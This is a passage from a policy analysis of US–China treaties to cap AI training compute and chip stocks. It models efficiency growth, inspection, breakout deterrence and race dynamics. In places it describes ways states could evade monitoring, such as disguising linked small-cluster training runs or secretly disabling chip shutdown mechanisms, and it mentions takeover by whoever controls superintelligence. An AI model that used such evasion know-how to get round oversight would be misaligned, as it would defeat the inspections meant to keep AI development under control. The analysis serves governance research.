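| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 10^26 | 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

At tenfold growth, the limit would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP within two years. MIRI's draft requires no approval or monitoring below that size.

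The 60-fold figure is the least reliable. For each level of capability, MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute, then averaged the slopes using subjective weights. Using the median slope instead gives 16-fold. Ho warns that such lines are often based on only a handful of models. He also doubts his own 2024 method, which assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time.

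Distillation also inflates some estimates, because analysts usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train its "teacher", the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. These gains are still real under a treaty that lets developers keep their old models, as MIRI's draft does, because developers can go on using those models as teachers. Distillation would help them reproduce existing abilities with less compute, but it would not take them beyond the best teacher.

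### Whether the gains depend on scale

A cap on training runs might also slow the growth of efficiency, because some improvements save a larger proportion of compute in larger runs, while others save the same proportion at any size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 FLOP and multiplies it a thousandfold at 10^25.

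Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much of past progress was of this kind. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They then compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level, which took more compute to reach.

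Extending these trends to the larger runs of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade might have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

If they are right, small clusters become dangerous more slowly than the headline rates imply. Limits on large runs would also prevent researchers from finding methods that work only at scale. But by their calculation, MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is nearly a hundred times the 2023 level, so developers would keep most of the gains they already have.

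The evidence for scale is suggestive but limited. Ho points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments no larger than 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond them. He thinks better training data explains much of the recent progress, partly because models improved over the previous year with little growth in training compute. A cap on the size of training runs would do little to stop companies from buying or generating better data.

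### How much research a cap would stop

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 training improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, he estimated the total FLOP of the experiments in the original paper and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the 36 would have fitted under various caps.

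A cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements, as would a limit of eight H100s. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and researchers could test them without training a model. Some of these still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across machines, needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s.

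The original Transformer experiments would have passed both tests. They took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could now do in 28 hours. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer was the most valuable improvement of the period, but most of its value appeared only in much larger runs. Researchers under a strict cap could therefore have invented it without learning how valuable it was.

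Barnett's count may understate or overstate how much compute improvements need. He could not include failed experiments, later tests at larger scale or the private methods of companies such as OpenAI, all of which might need more compute. But researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. The requirements are also rising. If the trend continues to 2028, the median improvement will need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that use significant compute will need 10^24 FLOP. Caps at those levels might then slow research.

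The caps Barnett studied are much stricter than a limit on individual runs. One would limit each developer to 10^21 FLOP a month, roughly what one H100 can do in that time. Under MIRI's limit, a laboratory could repeat almost any experiment in his catalogue thousands of times, which explains why MIRI wants to ban some research as well as large runs. Barnett also concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, since they already have enough chips for such experiments.

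### Replacing old chips with faster ones

Hardware is growing quickly too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI says growth may have slowed further since, though the evidence for that is not statistically significant. These figures cover only new sales; the world's total stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

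If chip stocks grow 2.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 7.5-fold. A perfect freeze on chips would cut that to threefold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the freeze would cut growth in effective compute only from 25-fold to tenfold.

A freeze on the number of chips would do even less, because owners could replace old chips with better ones. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* counts 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips as about 35,000 H100-equivalents, and the same number of newer 910Cs as more than twice that. Sales are already shifting toward more powerful chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of AI chips Broadcom shipped from its work with Google rose by 65 percent, while their total computing power doubled.

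Every unit that a treaty might use leaves some room for such upgrades:

| What the freeze counts | Change that stays within it | Increase in useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Ascend 910B to 910C | 2.2-fold |
| Chips | H100 to B300 | 2.5-fold |
| Megawatts | Nvidia's GB200 system to its Vera Rubin system | 5.4-fold |
| H100-equivalents | newer chips better suited to running AI agents | about 1.8-fold in a year |

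Inspectors can estimate a site's power use from outside, but a limit on power would loosen more than fivefold when the next generation of chips arrived. That figure comes from *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), which reports tests of one DeepSeek model on early samples.

Counting in H100-equivalents works much better, though it measures peak speed and misses improvements in memory and networking. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. This difference accounts for the last row, and is small enough to manage if negotiators revise the conversion table for each new chip. If they didn't, designers would improve whatever the unit left out, much as navies turned to cruisers when the Washington treaty limited battleships.

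### Three shocks over three years

Suppose that the two powers adopt one of the five formulas and three things then go wrong.

In the first case, Chinese chip factories improve far faster than anyone now forecasts, and the lagging power can increase its chip stock fivefold a year, while the leading power can increase its own 2.5-fold. In the second, one side discovers and keeps secret a method that makes its compute 7.2 times as productive, the gain Ho and colleagues attributed to the Transformer. In the third, 16 H100s become enough to train a dangerous model.

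The table shows the position after three years. The later columns start from the holdings in the first column. The last column assumes that inspectors fail to trace 1.5 percent of chips, as the AI Futures Project estimated.

| Formula | Holdings once Chinese production catches up | Ratio of effective compute if the leading power has the secret method | Ratio if the lagging power has it | Untraced clusters of 16 H100s, both sides |
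|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 90 and 10 | 65 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 | 16,000 |
| Headroom | 90 and 30 | 22 to 1 | 1 to 2.4 | 19,000 |
| Ratio of 5 to 3 | 90 and 54 | 12 to 1 | 1 to 4.3 | 22,500 |
| Parity at 90 | 90 and 90 | 7.2 to 1 | 1 to 7.2 | 28,000 |
| Capability threshold | 1,406 and 1,250 | 8.1 to 1 | 1 to 6.4 | 415,000 |

Rising Chinese production strains the freeze most. Without a treaty, China would have 1,250 units after three years and would nearly have caught up, but the freeze would hold it at 10. Under headroom, it would reach its cap in eight months and then have to stop too. The parity ceiling would accommodate the growth best from Beijing's point of view, but China would reach 90 units in 16 months. Washington, which might have signed expecting this to take three years, would feel cheated even though nobody had broken a rule.

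A secret algorithmic advance would undermine every limit on chips, and inspectors counting chips would not detect it. Under a freeze, the large American margin would partly protect Washington, which would still be slightly ahead if China made the discovery. Beijing would be more exposed, because it would face an American advantage of 65 to 1 if the United States made it. At parity, both sides would run the same risk. If inspectors could test the resulting model, a capability threshold would handle this case better than the chip ratios suggest, because a better algorithm would only bring its owner to the same limit sooner.

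Once small clusters are dangerous, the national totals hardly matter. Sixteen H100s are about a ten-thousandth of one unit, so even the lagging power's 10 units under a freeze would be enough for more than 100,000 such clusters. Formulas that permit more chips leave more of them untraced. The threshold does worst because it lets both stocks grow, and its testers cannot examine a model they don't know exists. Companies, criminals and third states could also own clusters of this size, so the danger would no longer come only from the two governments.

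### Why a shifting balance breaks agreements

Even a treaty that benefits both sides can fail if one of them expects to be weaker later. The political scientist Robert Powell analysed this problem in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). A state that is gaining strength can promise not to exploit its future position, but nobody can force it to keep the promise. Its rival may therefore choose a destructive conflict now, while it is still strong, over a deal that is better today but will get worse.

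Suppose two states under a treaty that caps compute have 100 points to divide in each of two periods, and each side's strength in points equals its percentage of total compute. If the treaty collapses, each side gets its strength at that moment, minus 10 points lost to the conflict, in both periods. With 90 percent of the compute, the leading power could break the treaty at once and get 80 points per period, or 160 in total.

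If the leading power keeps the treaty, the most it can get in the first period is all 100 points. In the second, the lagging power only has to offer it what it would get from a collapse at that time. Under parity, the leading power would then have a strength of 50, so it would get 40.

| Formula | Leading power's share of compute in the second period | Most it can get by keeping the treaty | What it gets by breaking it now |
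|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 90% | 180 | 160 |
| Headroom, 90 and 30 | 75% | 165 | 160 |
| Ratio of 5 to 3 | 62.5% | 152.5 | 160 |
| Parity at 90 | 50% | 140 | 160 |

The two sides together would get 200 points from keeping the treaty and 160 from a collapse, so there is always a way to divide the 200 that both would prefer to a collapse. Under parity, the lagging power would have to give its rival at least 60 points in the second period, but that is 20 more than it could be made to give, so the leading power has no reason to count on receiving them.

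The points are invented, but the comparison is useful. Headroom passes because it shifts the balance less than parity does. A more damaging collapse would also help. If each side lost 30 points instead of 10, the leading power would do as well by keeping even the parity treaty as by breaking it.

The freeze looks safest here only because its caps do not move. If Chinese factories caught up, the lagging power's strength would depend on what it could build after leaving the treaty, and the leading power might want to act before those factories were ready. A private advance in algorithms could shift the balance in either direction without warning. Negotiators can spread out the increases in a headroom schedule, but they cannot control when such advances happen.

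### Rules for adjusting a cap

Negotiators have four main ways to deal with rising efficiency: cut the limit on a fixed schedule, index it to measured efficiency, review it regularly, or let the treaty expire. The table starts from a training limit of 10^24 FLOP. The last two columns show how much compute a developer would have needed at the start to match what it could do under the legal limit after three years.

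| Rule | Legal limit after three years | If efficiency triples yearly | If it grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Scheduled cut to a third each year | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| Automatic indexing | 3.7 × 10^22 or 10^21 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Yearly review, both sides agree | 3.7 × 10^22 or 10^21 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Yearly review, one side always refuses | 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 10^27 |
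| Expiry after three years | none | no limit | no limit |

A schedule needs no measurements and no further agreement, so neither government can delay it. But negotiators have to guess in advance how fast efficiency will improve. If they assume it triples each year and it actually grows tenfold, the limit will be 37 times too loose after three years. If it only doubles each year, the limit will be more than three times too strict by then, and developers will not be able to train models that were legal when the treaty began.

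Indexing would correct these errors if the two sides could agree on the index. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the same series of improving models gains about 63 percent a year in efficiency when measured against the old LSTM design, and nothing when measured against an ordinary Transformer. American and Chinese experts could therefore honestly report very different rates, so the treaty would have to name the reference model and the test. Companies would also have a reason to hide their best methods, because revealing them would lower everyone's limit.

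Indexing suits training limits much better than stocks of chips, because lowering a training limit doesn't require destroying any chips. If the two powers cut their chip caps by two-thirds every year, the leading power's 90 units would shrink to 3.3 in three years, and it would have to scrap 96 percent of its chips. A headroom cap of 30 would fall in one year to 10, the amount the lagging power already holds.

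MIRI's draft relies on review, backed by an emergency power. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the treaty's technical body can immediately change the training limits and the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and either Washington or Beijing can veto that approval. A month may be long enough to respond to a sudden discovery, but a government that had made the discovery itself could wait and then veto the lower limit.

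A better default would be for the limit to fall every year unless both governments agreed to keep it where it was. A single veto would then make the treaty stricter instead of looser. Signing such a clause would be risky for each government, because its rival could insist on cuts that were no longer necessary. The treaty could contain that risk by setting a minimum that the limit could not go below without a new agreement.

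An expiry date restricts how far the limit can drift but does not correct it. Under a one-year treaty, the limit would loosen threefold at the 2024 estimate and tenfold at Ho's current one. The short term would also reduce the commitment problem, because the balance would have less time to shift. But when the treaty lapsed, both sides would release any software overhang they had built up. MIRI prefers no fixed end date and would keep the restrictions until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems.

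### How long compute limits remain workable

According to the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspection would also get harder over time. At threefold growth, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor would shrink by two-thirds each year, from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year and 2 after two. By the third year, inspectors would have to track single chips.

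The point at which a small cluster becomes dangerous depends on how much compute a dangerous model takes today, which nobody knows. If it takes 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a small cluster running for a year at 40 percent of peak speed could train an equivalent model after the following number of years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | 16 H100s | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.8 | 9.3 |
| 6-fold | 4.2 | 5.7 |
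| 10-fold | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 60-fold | 1.8 | 2.5 |

These dates are probably too early if efficiency depends on scale as much as Gundlach and colleagues believe, because small runs would gain less. They could be too late if developers learned to link many small clusters into one large training run. *The Closing Window*, which Barnett published in August 2026, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that such a run would produce, though a skilled operator might disguise it.

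Barnett gives no date after which compute limits would stop working and thinks nobody could recognise one in advance. Instead, he sorts 15 possible developments by how easily governments could undo them. A state that refuses inspection can later allow it, and governments could recover some untracked chips with difficulty. Continued progress in algorithms is almost impossible to reverse, since researchers cannot unlearn a published method. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they do not yet want a cap.

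He also argues that governments would need to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. This is possible now because relatively few people can advance the most capable systems, and inspectors could interview them. It would be much harder once AI systems did the research. That change is already under way at OpenAI, where Epoch AI found that researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

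## Whether the leader's margin or parity is safer

As AI systems take over AI research, a state that broke a compute treaty could gain ground faster and leave its rival less time to respond, which is one reason to let the leading power keep its extra compute. A state that is well ahead can slow down without being overtaken, spend compute on safety research, and restart in time if it catches the other side cheating. The 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, argues that every month of lead matters for safety because rivals in a tight race abandon caution for fear of each other. Anthropic argues that China is most likely to engage on safety if the United States has defended its compute advantage.

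Supporters of parity worry about what each side would do if one had an advantage. A lagging power that expects to lose has a reason to cheat or to gamble on a risky system. A leading power might use its margin to dominate. The AI Futures Project warns that even if the winner of a race made its AI safe, a tiny group could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. Two equal powers would have less reason to fear domination. Beijing, which rejects permanent second place, would also have less reason to leave the treaty.

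### What a ninefold advantage buys

Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because of its lead in compute. He estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. The leading American laboratory could therefore match its Chinese rival's speed with 29 percent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

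He also suggests the United States could hold its research compute at, say, twice China's and still extend its lead. By the same square-root rule, American research would be about 1.4 times as fast as China's. How much research compute this takes depends on how much total compute the lagging power is allowed. The table assumes the lagging power uses its full allowance and puts half of it into research.

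| Formula | Leading power's research | Left for the leading power | Left for the lagging power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, 90 and 10 | 10 | 80 | 5 |
| Headroom, 90 and 30 | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| Ratio of 5 to 3, 90 and 54 | 54 | 36 | 27 |
| Parity at 90 | 90 | 0 | 45 |

Under parity, the leading power would have to put everything into research to follow Parrack's suggestion, so it would have nothing left for safety.

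Parrack also thinks that slowing down might not delay progress much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. It would also give American laboratories time to protect their models and methods, which a rival could otherwise steal overnight.

He raises three objections to his own argument. The first is that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. In AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, China gathers 10 percent of the world's compute in one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American company would then have at most twice as much compute as the Chinese project and do research about 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise argues that concentrated compute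 matters more than national totals. Pooling therefore seriously threatens the American lead in research. It threatens the lead in running AI less, because chips in the national project cannot serve companies or the armed forces at the same time.

The second objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is slowing down. AI Futures Project thinks enforcement could determine whether the American lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or lasts beyond 2035. Rhodium Group finds Washington still undecided between enforcement and deal-making. A treaty that capped Chinese compute would reduce this risk, as long as inspectors could find smuggled chips.

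Finally, the United States might lose its lead by accident, for example by misjudging how far ahead it was. One recent comparison supports a lead of about six months. A reader replying to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) pointed out that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on Epoch AI's capability index, a level that an American model first exceeded on 23 April. This comparison doesn't show how long a six-month lead would last if the leader stopped.

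### Why a six-month lead can last a year

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work:

follower's monthly progress = own research + diffusion rate × gap to the leader

Suppose both sides have been moving at the same speed, and that the follower's own research runs at a constant rate. About four fifths of its progress then comes from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower continues at full speed at first. When it has closed half the gap, it has half as much left to learn, so it moves at 60 percent of its old speed. Just before it catches up, it has only its own research and moves at 20 percent. The whole journey takes 12 months:

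catch-up time = ln (1 + diffusion ÷ own research) ÷ diffusion rate = ln (4.9) ÷ 0.133 ≈ 12

In this simple version, a leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely, provided it still progresses faster than the follower could through its own research alone. At half speed, its lead would settle at the amount of progress it used to make in about 2.2 months. But if it then halted, the follower would catch up in only 6.8 months, so the slowdown would use up much of the leader's safety margin.

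These figures depend on how much China learns from American work, which nobody has measured. Gan calculates the diffusion share from the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, both judgments by the AI Futures Project. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lag would imply a share of 94 percent and an eight-month lag would imply 58 percent. The follower in his full model also does little research of its own, only as much as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute could support, whereas China has about a ninth of American compute.

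Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If Chinese laboratories stay within months of the frontier on such budgets, a large share of their progress probably comes from learning from others. This evidence is indirect, and talent may also explain part of how they keep up.

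### What it costs to deter a breakout

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to a 36-month pause, during which they stop research that makes models more capable but continue safety research. Their chips keep doubling every six months. The leader can respond in time to a secret advance by the follower only if inspectors discover it within the response window. This window is the follower's catch-up time minus any delay before the leader can restart.

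He gives each country the following payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch the cheater in time, its rival restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating does not pay if

chance of being caught × 1.0 + chance of success × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

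Under Gan's monitoring, a 32 percent chance of being caught is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a government that attempted a breakout anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

A follower that starts cheating later in the pause has more chips, so it catches up faster even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed. Inspectors therefore have less time to detect the cheating and need to work harder. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring.

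| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of monitoring to each country | Gain left after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain disappears when the window falls to 6.9 months, at month 18.9. Changing one assumption at a time moves that date a long way:

| Change | Last month in which both would cooperate |
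|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Chips double every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. Halving the cost of monitoring helps until month 31.8. After that, a cheater could not catch up before the pause ends and the leader restarts on schedule.

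Gan says he chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. When he replaces the mild risks in the payoffs with his scenario's 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating. The conclusion that growing chip stocks make a pause harder to police is more reliable.

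### Equal compute and the response window

A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither side would agree to pay for at Gan's baseline cost. At half that cost, they could start a pause, but his formula implies the pause would last only about five months.

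The same formula can be applied to the treaty formulas. For a follower that relies on its own research alone,

catch-up time = (1 ÷ g) × ln [1 + (1 − e^(−6g)) ÷ √c]

where g is the monthly growth rate of research capacity (ln 2 ÷ 12) and c is the follower's compute divided by the leader's at the start. Suppose that the treaty holds both stocks at their caps, and that a cheater's chips start doubling every six months again when it breaks out.

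| Lagging power's compute | Formula that allows it | Months to reach the leader's frozen position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | freeze | 10.9 |
| 30 | headroom, or parity at 30 | 7.1 |
| 54 | ratio of 5 to 3 | 5.6 |
| 90 | parity at 90 | 4.4 |

Diffusion would shorten all of these times, but only the 5 to 3 ratio and parity at 90 fall clearly below the 6.9 months that Gan's example requires. The follower's catch-up time depends on its own compute, so a low parity ceiling gives the leader as much warning as a headroom formula with the same cap for the follower, but the leader would restart with only a third of its former chips. Holding stocks at a cap also removes the main cause of the shrinking window, which in Gan's account shrinks only while chips accumulate.

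A margin has a drawback in this model too. A country with more compute would probably win more control in a race, so its rival would gain less from cooperating on the original terms. In Gan's example, raising the leader's expected share from 50 to 60 percent ends cooperation at month 2.9, while lowering it to 45 percent extends cooperation to month 25.7. A treaty that gives the leader more time to respond can therefore also give the follower less reason to comply.

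### What the race models support

The best-known model of a technology race favours a margin, although people often cite such models in support of parity. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. Each team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival succeeds.

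Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ, chooses safety s, and faces a rival with enmity e. To win, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). It therefore holds back as long as

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60 percent chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving enmity to 0.25 doubles the safety level the leader can choose and cuts the chance of disaster to 20 percent. With no lead, neither team takes any precautions.

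That result assumes that the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. The more decisive the race, the more a small lead raises the chance of winning. In the paper's formula, a lead of 0.2 can mean a 55 percent chance at low decisiveness and 98 percent at high. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Revealing capabilities reduces the overall danger except when the race is highly decisive. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but drastically cut safety if they are close. Inspectors who confirmed that two states were level could therefore make the situation more dangerous if the treaty collapsed.

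The case for parity is stronger when the rivals are very hostile. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the paper, a larger gap raises the danger when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. A state that sees its rival's victory as almost as bad as a disaster has little to lose by taking the risk.

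*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this concern with behavioural evidence. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, though they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Unsafe development was faster and gave them a chance to catch up. A well-enforced limit on research would remove that chance, so the experiment is better evidence about why a lagging state might leave a treaty than about how it would behave under inspection.

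All these models describe races without a treaty. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) comes closer to describing a mutual halt. In its model, when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each of two firms wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will give up first. Equal compute would not solve that problem without good monitoring.

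### Whether mutual vulnerability requires parity

Another argument for parity comes from nuclear deterrence. If each side can destroy the other's data centers, as in Plan A, neither gains much by breaking out. A large margin could weaken this deterrent. Suppose the leading power has 90 units of compute, the lagging power has 10, and a strike on either destroys 80 percent of its compute. The leading power would still have 18 units, more than the lagging power's original 10, while the lagging power would have 2. If each started with 30 units, both would be left with 6.

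But equal vulnerability matters more than equal stocks. If the lagging power could destroy 95 percent of the leader's compute, the leader would have only 4.5 units left and could not count on winning. CSIS similarly argues that China can compete in AI without parity, much as a state can deter a nuclear attack without matching its rival's arsenal. A treaty could therefore leave the leader with more chips if it placed enough of them where the lagging power could destroy them.

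Forethought doubts that such exposure would last. A state planning to break out could disrupt its rival's military operations, fly in troops to defend its own data centers, and secretly disable any shutdown mechanism in the chips. One precaution would be to keep each country's forces away from its own data centers. If a third power such as Europe caught up in AI and put some data centers within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States could not destroy them all by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

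### How large a lead is decisive

The disagreement is partly about how much a state could do with a temporary lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the winner's advantage as a variable from 0, where being first brings no benefit, to 1, where the winner takes everything. This advantage depends on how hostile the rivals are, how much of the new technology spreads to the loser, and how fast a technical lead becomes a military one.

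In Gan's example, parity is much safer if a short lead is not decisive. When two countries have equal models and equal compute, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is decisive, no agreement between them works. If a decisive lead takes nine months' worth of progress, cooperation lasts until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4. If a cheater must complete all 18 months of progress to the most advanced AI in the model, cooperation lasts until month 22.8.

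The same uncertainty affects the case for a margin. In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the frozen leader, but after the pause ends on schedule, the leader still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6. The breakout is a serious threat only if the follower can do something decisive while it is temporarily ahead. If a six-month lead is enough for that, the United States may have a decisive lead now, and China would have to rely on American restraint. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also matter.

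Governments could test this directly by setting the newest models to attack realistic copies of military and industrial networks defended by models three, six or twelve months older. If year-old models could still defend the networks, a short breakout would be less frightening, at least in cyberspace. If models only three months old failed, neither parity nor a six-month margin would give much protection. Similar trials could measure how long an army or a factory takes to put a better model to use.

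### Whether the leader would spend its margin on safety

A margin makes the world safer only if the leader uses it for safety. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 41 percent if the leader puts 5 percent of its compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety. Without the foreign race, a leader going at full speed would put half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety.

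A leader can pay for some safety work without giving up any of its lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates, for example, that tests for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million for a model that costs at least $25 billion to train. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) describes a larger commitment, "burning the lead". Companies that take the danger seriously would stop just short of superintelligence and spend their remaining two or six months on alignment research, with help from their most advanced models. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop capability research and move staff to alignment and products, then resume training if its rivals do not follow.

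There are good reasons to doubt that a leader would slow down. The AI Futures Project expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead and not to slow down unilaterally. President Trump has rejected a slowdown even though he believes the United States is ahead. A company that stopped early would also lose revenue and could not be sure that the next company would use the time any better.

Even a careful leader would not remove the danger from the follower's models. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month mutual pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger from both projects, but only to 79 percent if the follower later completes its own. Safety research reduces the danger more when the follower uses it too. If both countries complete their projects, a 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 94 percent chance of catastrophe, but this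 falls to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety.

Audited records of how companies use their compute would show whether a leader was using its margin for safety. In Larsen and Dean's hypothetical disclosure, only 4 percent of a company's compute goes to safety and other research that does not improve capabilities. If the safety share rose as the American lead grew, Beijing would have some evidence that the United States was using its margin to be more cautious. The main safety argument for letting the United States keep that margin would fail if companies used the extra compute to improve capabilities instead.
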